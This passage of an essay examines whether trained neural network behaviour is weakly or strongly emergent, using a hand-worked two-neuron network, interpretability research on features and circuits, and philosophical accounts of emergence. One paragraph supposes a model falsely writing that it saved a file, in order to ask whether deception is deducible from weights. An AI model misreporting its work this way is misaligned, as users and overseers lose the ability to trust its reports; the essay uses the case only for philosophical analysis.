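# Weak and Strong Emergence in Trained Neural Networks

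## The parts and the behaviour of a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program made up of a great many small arithmetic units. Training adjusts the numbers inside these units using examples. Such networks recognise images, translate languages and, as large language models, write text and code. Philosophers call a property of a whole emergent when it arises from the parts and yet in some sense goes beyond them. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts, but only by simulating them step by step. Trained networks are a good test for both notions because anyone who has the file that stores a network can look up every number in it.

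Many machine-learning papers call an ability "emergent" when it is absent from smaller models and appears in larger ones. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found that this definition is the most used in the academic literature. Here the word has its philosophical sense, which concerns how a single network of any size relates to its parts.

Researchers have every number in a trained network exactly, can compute its output for any input, can change anything inside it and can repeat each experiment perfectly, yet they still do not understand the network as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this a paradox in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A physicist in the same position would see every particle and move each atom at will. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges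 this lack of understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses some words over others, or why a usually accurate model occasionally makes a mistake. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. With a neural network, programmers write only the training procedure, so they "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

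### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in a neural network takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. Because biases are the same kind of setting as weights, "weights" will refer to both.

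Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from an input to an output. It uses only multiplication, addition and the fixed function, and the same input always gives the same output. Without the fixed function, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

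Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and works out for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce the error and repeats the process many times, without anyone deciding what a particular neuron should do.

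Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a type of network called a transformer. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back in. Barez and colleagues write this as an equation in which, leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after any layer equals the stream at the start plus everything the layers so far have added. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. The rest come from blocks of ordinary neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. These additions are less separable than the equation makes them look, because what a layer adds depends on what earlier layers have added. At the end, the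 network gives a probability for every possible next token.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Between them and the output y sit two "hidden" neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All the weights from the inputs are 1, h2 has a bias of −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. This is the same calculation as in the MLP block of a transformer, except that it is much smaller and a person picked the weights. There are only four possible inputs, so one can calculate the output for each.

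| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Neither hidden neuron computes this. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on, while h2 gives 1 only when both are on. When both inputs are on, the output weight of −2 on h2 cancels the 2 from h1.

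No single ReLU neuron can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a neuron had weights a and b and bias c. To output 1 when only one input is on, it needs a + c = 1 and b + c = 1. To output 0 when both are off, it needs c to be 0 or less. But then with both inputs on, its sum is a + b + c = 2 − c, so it outputs at least 2 instead of 0. Detecting "exactly one" therefore takes several neurons in a suitable arrangement. Barez and colleagues recall that Minsky and Papert studied in 1969 what particular architectures can and cannot represent, and that the results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research.

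### Four candidates for the components

Whether a network's behaviour follows from its components depends on what counts as a component. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the choice of components as a hypothesis about the particular case, because the parts a method reveals may not be the ones that explain the behaviour.

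Weights are the smallest parts considered here. In the small network, they determine the whole table of outputs if we also know each weight's position and that the hidden neurons apply ReLU. A list of their values alone would not be enough, because swapping the two output weights changes the four outputs to 0, −2, −2 and −3.

Neurons are the next candidate for the parts. Someone who studies h1 and h2 separately could correctly report that h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects when both are on, but this would not determine the network's output. The same two neurons give "at least one input is on" with output weights of 1 and −1, and "both inputs are on" with weights of 0 and 1.

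In large networks, it is often hard to work out even what a single neuron does, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they are combined with others.

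This is why many researchers moved on to studying features. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as a direction in the network's activation space, which can be thought of as a weighted combination of neuron activations. Barez and colleagues also allow other geometric shapes and add a causal condition: the feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept, and changing that activation must change the associated behaviour.

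In the small network, the combination h1 − 2·h2 is a direction that represents "exactly one input is on", and it doesn't align with either neuron. The combination h1 − h2 represents "at least one input is on". An observer could calculate this second combination from the hidden layer, but the network never calculates it. Hu and colleagues warn that a network may not use the information a researcher can decode from its activations.

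A network may have far more features than neurons. The leading explanation, superposition, is that training packs many features into the same neurons as overlapping directions. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in the mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

The move away from neurons is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that the field misread its classic evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He claims the same is true of most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.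 According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. The same summary includes two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even if Cammarata is right, interpreting the neurons is only a first step, because both hidden neurons of the small network are perfectly readable and still do not determine y.

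A circuit is a set of features or neurons, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Circuits therefore supply some of the information missing from a description of the features or neurons alone. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Mechanistic interpretability research looks for such features and circuits to explain what a trained network does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that this work has been compared with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which means recovering the algorithm from the machine code.

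Barez and colleagues point out that researchers use "circuit" both for the parts that produce the answer to one particular query and for a minimal set of parts that reproduces an ability across a whole dataset. In the small network, the path from the inputs through h1 to y is a circuit only in the first sense. It accounts for the entire output for the input (1, 0), because h2 gives 0. It also gives the right answer for (0, 0) and (0, 1), but for (1, 1) it gives 2 instead of 0.

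### Three kinds of behaviour

"What the network does" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a single output, such as the 1 that the small network returns for (1, 0). It can also mean an input-wide property, which is a fact about the outputs over a whole set of inputs. For example, y never rises above 1. Establishing this takes four forward passes, one for each possible input. With thirty on-or-off inputs instead of two, there would be more than a billion cases, and a language model has vastly more possible prompts than that. Many claims about safety are claims about input-wide properties. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

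A network also has long-run behaviour when its outputs return as inputs. A language model writes text this way. The system uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose each new input pair for the small network is the old x2 followed by the output y. Starting from (0, 1), the output is 1 and the next pair is (1, 1). That gives 0, so the next pair is (1, 0). That gives 1, so the pair is (0, 1) again and the network repeats this three-step cycle forever. The cycle follows only from the weights and the feedback rule together. If both inputs took the value of y instead, the same start would give 1, then 0 at every later step.

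Pairing each of the four kinds of component with each of the three kinds of behaviour gives twelve questions about whether the behaviour can be deduced from the components. The answers are not all the same, even for a network with two hidden neurons.

| What one has | The output for (1, 0) | That y is never above 1 | The cycle from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, their places and the ReLU rule | Yes, by one forward pass | Yes, by covering all four inputs | Yes, given the feedback rule |
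| A separate description of each hidden neuron | No: output weights of 0 and 1 would give 0 | No: output weights of 1 and 0 would allow 2 | No |
| The feature "exactly one input is on", and the fact that y equals it | Yes, at once | Yes, if the label holds for every input | Yes, given the feedback rule |
| The circuit through h1 alone | Yes | No: it gives 2 for (1, 1) | No, even given the feedback rule |

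Before the row for the feature can save any work, someone must check that the label "exactly one input is on" is right for every input. In this network, that means working through the same cases the label was meant to let us skip. A large model has too many cases to check, so the label is usually based on a sample of them.

The circuit is right on three of the four inputs and on the first step of the run, but its one mistake has large consequences over many steps. Without h2, the network adds its two inputs. Under the same feedback rule and from the same start, it gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each output the sum of the previous two. These outputs grow without limit, while the real network repeats its cycle. Language models pose the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and Barez and colleagues report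 that it remains hard to identify the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

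## Strong emergence and deducibility in principle

Every "no" in the table of twelve questions came from a description that omitted something, such as the output weights or the second hidden neuron. With the complete description, all three answers were yes. A behaviour would be strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from a complete description.

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent if it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". "Even in principle" means that practical limits don't matter. Chalmers imagines a superhuman being doing the deducing, so a truth that would take a person a billion years to work out still counts as deducible. His earlier *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) gives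 the definition without requiring that the phenomenon arise from the low-level domain, a requirement that matters below for questions of meaning. His "weak emergence" covers any deducible truth that is surprising, which is a looser standard than requiring that the truth be derivable only by simulation.

Other philosophers define strong emergence by what the whole can do. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau says that a strongly emergent property has irreducible causal powers, which cannot be explained by adding up the powers of the parts. Jessica Wilson (2024) gives a more exact definition in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, where a property S is strongly emergent from a lower-level property P if S depends on P at the same moment and has at least one power that is not a power of P. A power is the contribution that a property makes to what a thing can bring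 about. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass.

In Wilson's definition, P is a property of the whole arrangement of parts. The small network can detect that exactly one input is on. Neither of its hidden neurons can do this alone, but it is not a new power in her sense, because the two neurons already have it when connected by those weights.

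### Downward causation and the exclusion argument

On both definitions, the high-level property depends on the parts. Philosophers often express this dependence as supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The temperature of a gas, for example, supervenes on the motion of its molecules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, this "cannot" is typically absolute in accounts of weak emergence, but holds only given the laws of nature in accounts of strong emergence. Supervenience therefore does not guarantee deducibility. If a special law tied a high-level property to certain arrangements of parts, someone who knew only the parts and their own laws could not deduce that the property was present.

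A property with new powers must have effects. When a property affects the parts beneath it, philosophers call this downward causation. Much downward causation is unproblematic. In Bedau's example, a wave demolishes a sandcastle and so dislodges a particular grain of sand. The wave is just moving water, and the grain moves because water molecules hit it. A strongly emergent wave would push the grain in some way that the molecules do not. Jaegwon Kim (2006) holds in *Emergence* that emergentists have yet to explain coherently how such an influence could work.

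Kim's own objection is known as the exclusion argument. Wilson presents it as a conflict between six premises, each of which looks reasonable. Take a person whose thirst makes them reach for a glass of water:

1. The thirst depends at each moment on a state of the brain.
2. The thirst and the brain state are both real.
3. The thirst has effects, such as the reaching.
4. The thirst and the brain state are two different things.
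5. Every physical effect has a purely physical cause. Philosophers call this causal closure.
6. An effect does not have two separate causes that were each sufficient for it, except in coincidences, as when two rocks hit a window at once.

The thirst causes the reaching, by the third premise, and the reaching also has a physical cause, presumably the brain state, by the fifth. Since the thirst and the brain state are different things, the reaching has two sufficient causes, and unlike in the case of the two rocks, this is not a coincidence. At least one premise must be false. Kim rejects the fourth and identifies the thirst with the brain state. Strong emergentists reject the fifth and hold that the brain state alone was not enough to move the arm. Wilson's weak emergentists reject the sixth and hold that the powers of the thirst are some of the brain state's own powers, so the two causes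 act through a single power and do not compete.

The same conflict can arise between a feature and the neurons that make it up. In Amodei's example, a feature for Texas helps to activate a feature for Austin. The activations that make up the Texas feature, together with the weights, already determine their contribution to the next layer. If the feature is just a combination of those activations, it is not a second cause. A strongly emergent Texas feature would need to have an effect that the activations and weights do not produce.

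### Why Wilson does not rely on failed deduction

Wilson has two reasons for defining strong emergence in terms of powers. The first is that philosophers who write about failed deductions treat them as a sign of real novelty in the world, so it is clearer to define the novelty directly. Chalmers, for example, infers from a failure of deduction that nature must contain additional fundamental laws.

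Wilson's second reason is that deductions can also fail, in some sense, where nothing new is present. John Stuart Mill and C. D. Broad took non-linear behaviour and failures of prediction as signs of fundamentally new powers. Wilson considers this reasonable for its time, but researchers later discovered and built complex systems that were non-linear and very hard to predict but clearly had no new powers. Neural networks also fit this description, because ReLU makes them non-linear and a programmer can list every operation in them.

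This second reason is weaker against Chalmers than against Mill and Broad. Such systems usually lack a formula that gives the result without the intermediate steps, but Chalmers does not require one. He counts a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, as deducible even if deducing it takes a lot of calculation.

The two definitions can still disagree. A kind of experience that nobody could deduce and that had no effects would be strongly emergent for Chalmers but not for Wilson. The opposite case appears in *Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence*, which argues that, for the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, chemical facts are deducible in principle from physical ones, yet chemical things have powers that physical things lack. If that reading is right, Lonergan's account conflicts with Wilson's view, reported in the same paper, that failed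 deduction is necessary but not sufficient for strong emergence. A network could therefore in theory pass one test and fail the other, so it should be assessed against both.

### The argument for deducible outputs

There is a short argument that a network's behaviour is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

1. The weights, the architecture, the number format and any random draws fix every output.
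2. Anyone who has all of these can calculate the output.
3. The behaviour in question is a pattern in the outputs.

The architecture specifies which units feed into which and what fixed function each applies. The number format determines how many digits the computer keeps. If the three premises hold, somebody with unlimited time could deduce the network's behaviour. Chalmers accepts this conclusion in a 1990 note attached to the 2002 paper, where he lists connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among systems whose emergent properties are deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty". He does not argue for it there, so the premises need separate testing.

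On paper, the same input always gives the same output, but on a real chip it may not, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then does the same again, ending with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run large networks split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary from one run to the next. The difference is usually tiny, but if two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and the model may then continue a different text.

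Random sampling is a more obvious problem for the first premise. Suppose a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.4. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "Paris" if the number is below 0.6. A draw of 0.73 produces "Lyon", and nobody could deduce that result from the weights and the prompt alone.

In both cases, the missing information is about the parts and belongs in the micro facts. The output follows once the order in which the chip did its sums, the rounding rule and the number 0.73 are added. Bedau's definition of the micro facts already includes chance events at the lowest level whenever a system's rules are not deterministic. Many programs generate their "random" numbers by a formula from a starting number called a seed, and the seed can then be added instead of the random numbers.

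This reply works only if there are limits on what counts as a micro fact. If "the model answers Lyon" counted as one, the answer would be deducible from itself. The random draw avoids this problem because one can record the number 0.73 without knowing anything about the model or the question, and the same number could have produced "Paris" if the probabilities had been different.

Chalmers distinguishes two tests of deducibility. In the easier one, a superhuman being must deduce the high-level facts from the position of every particle at every time. In the harder one, it must deduce them from only the low-level laws and the starting conditions. A world that passed only the easier test might contain an intermediate kind of emergence, in which certain high-level arrangements influence what the particles do next. A network without random draws passes the harder test, because its weights and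 input are enough to work out every activation. If a network samples from physical noise, the deduction also requires the draws. The network is then unpredictable, but it would show the intermediate kind of emergence only if something at a high level influenced the draws.

The second premise is true almost by definition once "can" means "can in principle", and for that reason it is not very informative. Consider the claim that a model never gives a certain answer, with no random sampling, to any prompt of exactly 1,000 tokens. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,000 such prompts, or about 10 to the power of 4,699. The number is finite, so the claim is deducible in principle, although no computer could ever go through the cases. (A run that never ends is a harder matter, because of what computer scientists call the halting problem.)

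Calculating a network's output from its weights is a deduction, even though it is also a way of running the network. A correct calculation of all the network's activations is a forward pass, whether a chip or a person with a pencil does it. Storms are different, because calculating a storm doesn't produce one. Someone might therefore object that calculating a network's output is observing the network rather than deducing what it does. But each line in the table for the small network follows from the weights by arithmetic, and nobody had to watch a machine to fill it in.

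Hansen (2021), in *Strong Emergence and its Relation to Philosophy of Mind*, explains Kim's view that people can predict a strongly emergent property only by induction. They expect a system to have the property because they have seen it in others with exactly the same structure, so they could not predict it for a structure that nobody had met before. But one can calculate a neural network's output from its weights and a prompt, even if nobody has ever run those weights or written that prompt.

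### Outputs that mean something

The third premise is the weakest of the three. Saying that a model refers to Paris adds a claim about meaning to the claim that it writes the word "Paris". Suppose people on two planets trained networks on identical texts and ended up with identical weights, but the texts on one planet were about our Paris and those on the other were about a different city with the same name, streets and history. The two networks would produce the same sentences, but only the first network's would be about our Paris, at least if the reference of a word depends partly on which things its users have dealt with.

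If so, the weights do not settle what the word refers to. This does not make reference strongly emergent relative to the weights, because on the 2006 definition a strongly emergent phenomenon has to arise from the low-level domain, and reference does not arise from the weights alone. Similarly, nobody could deduce from a banknote's paper and ink that it is worth ten euros, since its value depends on a central bank and on what shopkeepers accept. In both cases the low-level domain is too small. For reference, it would also have to include the city, the people who wrote the training texts and the people who read the answers.

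Philosophers disagree about whether meaning follows even from this larger domain. Chalmers has argued, in part with Frank Jackson, that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce every other high-level fact, including those of biology and economics. The deduction would be a priori, meaning it would require a grasp of the concepts but no further observation. The two planets give this view some support, because many readers will be able to say which city each network's sentences are about even though the description never mentions reference.

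But they also give a reason for doubt, because another reader might hold that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it, and so disagree about the same two planets. The two readers agree on all the physical facts. Unless one of them has misunderstood the word "refers", the facts and the concept together seem not to settle the matter. Chalmers could answer that one of them has not reflected enough, but it is hard to see what would show whether he is right. The dispute is less pressing on Wilson's approach. Discussing the shape of water molecules, she denies that physicalists must be able to replace every high-level term in an explanation with low-level ones. In her view, a failure to do so would not show that anything has a new power.

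Claims about deception raise the same difficulty and some others. Suppose a model writes that it has saved a file when it has not. The sentence is false because of the state of a disk. Whether the model deceived the user or made a mistake may depend on whether it represented the truth while writing the falsehood. The activations provide part of the answer, and they follow from the weights and the input just as the outputs do. But computing the activations does not determine which patterns would count as believing or intending something. Someone who could deduce every word a model will write would therefore still have no agreed way to deduce that it will deceive.

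The argument therefore covers only behaviour that can be described as a pattern in the tokens, together with records of the model's surroundings if necessary. This leaves out some of what people ordinarily call behaviour but still includes a great deal. For example, it includes "the model writes that it saved the file when the disk contains no such file", which captures much of what a worried user would want to know.

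### Consciousness

Chalmers believes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. He mentions two well-known arguments. The first is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems to involve no contradiction.

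Wilson rejects both arguments. She doubts that the scientist knows all the physical facts, because some may be knowable only to a person who has had the experience. She also argues that inference to the best explanation is a better guide to what is possible than what people can conceive, and that it is far from clear that the world without consciousness would count as possible by that standard. Bedau leaves open whether the failure to explain consciousness from lower-level facts reflects strong emergence or just ignorance.

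If Chalmers is right and some network is conscious, facts about its experiences might be impossible to deduce from its weights. Its outputs, including any descriptions of those experiences, would still follow from the weights. Chalmers separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour and notes that a world could contain emergent qualities without emergent behaviour. Consciousness could change an output only by changing the value of some unit during the computation.

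### A unit that departs from its equation

Under the causal-powers definition, a strongly emergent property of a network would have a new power over the network's outputs. But something like causal closure holds in a network, because a unit's inputs and its equation completely determine its value. For the property to have this power, at least one unit would have to take a value other than the one its equation gives.

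In the small network with both inputs on, h2 should be 1 and y should be 0. If h2 instead took the value 0.5 whenever it was part of the complete network, y would be 2 − 2·0.5 = 1. Running the network again on a second machine would be a poor test for this, because a power that came with the whole arrangement might appear there too. A better test would be to record the inputs that reach h2 during a full run, calculate h2 separately from its equation, and compare the result with the value h2 took in the run.

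A mismatch alone would be weak evidence of strong emergence, because faulty chips and cosmic rays sometimes alter numbers in a computer's memory in ways that ordinary physics explains. To suggest strong emergence, the mismatch would have to recur on sound hardware whenever the network had a particular high-level property, and in a way that the physics of the chip could not explain. Wilson thinks that evidence of this general kind is possible. She points out that physicists introduced a new fundamental force, the weak nuclear interaction, after a form of radioactivity called beta decay appeared to violate conservation laws. On her account, a strongly emergent property would likewise involve an additional fundamental interaction that appears only in sufficiently complex systems.

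An engineer who found such a mismatch could make the outputs deducible again by changing the rule for h2 to "apply ReLU, except when the rest of the network is in this state". Chalmers considers the same move in physics and replies that it only changes the wording, because laws that ignore the larger arrangement would still be incomplete. Wilson discusses a related worry, the "collapse" objection that the parts inherit any supposedly new power. One of her answers is that a power is new relative to a list of basic interactions. The power to set h2 to 0.5 would be new relative to multiplication, addition and ReLU, but not relative to a list that included the exception.

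Neither Bedau nor Wilson cites a mismatch of this kind in a neural network. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science, and Wilson sees little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems that do not involve minds. These judgements concern science in general and do not rest on comparing a network's units with their equations. Engineers who move a network to a new type of chip often compare its activations with a reference calculation to find bugs, and they would probably notice a large, systematic discrepancy.

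## Deduction from parts studied in isolation

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad asked whether a person could deduce what a whole does after studying its parts only separately or in other wholes. This is harder than deducing a network's output from its weights, which uses facts about that particular network.

### Broad's definition and common salt

Broad considers wholes made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. He supposes that all such wholes share certain characteristic properties, and that the parts can also occur in other arrangements. The properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in differently arranged wholes. *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* (Kim, 2009) says this knowledge should include all the laws that hold at the level of the parts. The deduction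 may also use knowledge of what R is, but not observations of how anything with that arrangement behaves. Chalmers's definition has no such restriction, so more things can count as emergent under Broad's.

One of Broad's examples is common salt, a compound of sodium and chlorine. As far as anyone knew in 1925, he wrote, nobody could deduce how salt behaves from complete knowledge of sodium, chlorine and their other compounds, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride. He still held that the elements completely determine a compound's properties. Silver chloride, for instance, has the same properties whenever silver and chlorine combine in the same way. But he thought the law connecting the elements to the compound might be "unique and ultimate", in which case people could learn it only by observing silver chloride.

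Chemical evidence soon counted against these examples. Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the years around Broad's book, describes electrons and atomic nuclei with equations that do not mention any particular compound. *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) reports a case involving sodium and chlorine, the two elements in Broad's own example. In 2013, researchers calculated that at pressures between 20 and 200 gigapascals, these elements should form stable compounds that break the usual one-to-one ratio, including NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl. They then made both by heating and squeezing salt with extra sodium or chlorine between two diamonds. Physicists had learned the laws behind the calculation from other substances, which Broad's definition allows. The result does not refute the definition itself, because Broad had said only that salt seemed emergent on the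 evidence of his time.

### The collapse problem

Elanor Taylor objects that Broad's definition leaves nothing emergent. Sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. Anyone with complete knowledge of sodium would know this, and could deduce in one step that salt dissolves in water. The parts of any whole have some property like this, so every property of the whole becomes deducible. Taylor calls this the collapse problem, because the supposedly emergent property collapses into the properties of the parts.

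If we exclude from the deduction every property that concerns what a part does in combination with others, far too much counts as emergent. Hardly anyone would call it emergent that two 2-kilogram bricks weigh 4 kilograms together, yet this doesn't follow from facts about each brick alone. One also has to know that weights add up, which is a fact about combinations. Broad's phrase "in other wholes" helps here, because one could learn the rule from piles of three or four bricks. It is hard to allow this rule while still excluding sodium's property of making something soluble with chlorine, and Taylor doubts that anyone can do so in a principled way.

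Baysan and Wilson proposed four repairs in 2017. Fritzman sets them out with Taylor's replies:

- Sodium has the power to make something soluble only indirectly, through salt, which has the power directly. Taylor sees no independent reason to accept this distinction.
- Sodium has only a "lightweight" disposition, meaning that it is a precondition for solubility, while salt has the substantial one. Taylor answers that sodium and chlorine can still combine into something soluble, so the parts have the power anyway.
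- A power is new relative to a list of basic interactions. Taylor asks how to count powers, and whether the power to fall, for example, is a different power from the power to dive.
- An emergent property must belong to an emergent object, which is distinct from its parts. Taylor considers this the least economical repair. She adds that it starts from cases people already regard as emergent and then fits the criteria to them.

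Another reply is that sodium lacks the troublesome property. Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica* together, but it would be wrong to say that either of them wrote it. Similarly, the ability to form salt may belong to sodium and chlorine jointly and to neither alone. Fritzman expects defenders of the collapse problem to insist that each element has its own share of the ability, and thinks the debate will end in stalemate.

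Taylor's own proposal allows a property to be emergent at one time and not at another. She calls a system's property emergent if no explanation is available of why the system's parts, in that arrangement, always produce it. The solubility of salt may then have been emergent in 1925 and stopped being so when chemists explained it. This avoids the collapse, but a network's properties could likewise stop being emergent once someone published a good enough explanation of them.

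Fritzman tries to defeat the collapse problem while accepting its terms. Whether sodium and chlorine form NaCl or NaCl₃ depends on the pressure, so the deduction needs information about the arrangement as well as the elements. He argues that covering all possible arrangements would take more information than the universe contains, and concludes that strong emergence is everywhere. His argument works only if "impossible to deduce" means physically impossible. By that standard, a claim about a language model's behavior on every 1,000-token prompt would be strongly emergent unless someone found a quicker way to establish it than checking each prompt. Chalmers sets such limits aside when he says "in principle", so he and Fritzman mean different things by "impossible".

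A simpler rule follows from Broad's own wording. A property of a part counts only if someone could learn it, or work it out, without observing this kind of whole. Sodium's property of forming something soluble with chlorine counts if someone could work it out from facts about electrons, and then salt is not emergent. The property does not count if people can learn it only by observing salt. Defenders of the collapse problem can reply that sodium has the property by natural law either way, and that how an ideal knower learned of it is irrelevant. But Broad was asking what follows from one body of knowledge rather than another.

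### Neurons and features as parts

Neurons pass this test easily. Anyone can learn the ReLU rule without seeing a particular network run, and the outputs follow once the weights supply Broad's arrangement R. In the two-input network, h2 has the property of helping to detect "exactly one input is on" when joined to h1 by the right output weights. This is the same sort of property as sodium's, but it doesn't prevent the deduction here because it follows from the neuron's equation. Attention heads have explicit equations too, so no output of a transformer is emergent in Broad's sense relative to these parts and their wiring.

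Sometimes we can deduce from the equation of one unit what the rest of a network must contain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's language models add numbers. Suppose a unit adds up one contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total is positive. Such a unit cannot respond only to pairs that sum to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals would be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the paper reports features for such steps, including one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

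Features are harder to study in isolation than neurons, because researchers use the whole network to find and label them. They run the network on a large body of text, record its activations, and train a second program to rebuild these from a small number of active features. They then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it and looking at the tokens it makes more likely. The label therefore describes how the feature behaves inside that network. If a label such as "say Austin" includes the feature's effect on the output, deducing that the model will output "Austin" is trivial, like deducing that salt dissolves from the fact that sodium makes soluble salt. The output can't be deduced from a label that leaves out this effect.

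Such labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, an exhaustive check that is impossible for most features. They found that they had mislabeled the "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after it in the text.

Even a correct list of features does not determine what a network does, because a feature's effect can depend on which others are active. In the two-input network, for example, turning input x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is off but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is on, so x1 has no single effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, features for well-known people suppress features for "can't answer". An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to mention the suppressed features, which a list of active features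 would omit. These interactions are a difficulty for enumerative safety, the hope of showing that a model is safe by checking a list of all its features.

One could add the rules of interaction to the list. Ameisen and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly each learned feature feeds into others. A feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections with features that had no clear relation to games. A strong connection can have no effect because the two features are never active together, so the researchers adjusted the connections using records of which features are active together on real text. This made many more of the connections understandable, but it used information about the whole network in operation, which Broad's test excludes.

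In experiments on the sum 36 + 59, reasoning from feature labels explained one result but not another. When researchers reversed the activation of the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

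### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit includes the connections that a list of features lacks, but several circuits may account for the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on.

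They first tried every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. Next they tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "both inputs are on" or "at least one input is on", in a way that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total, and most were incompatible with one another.

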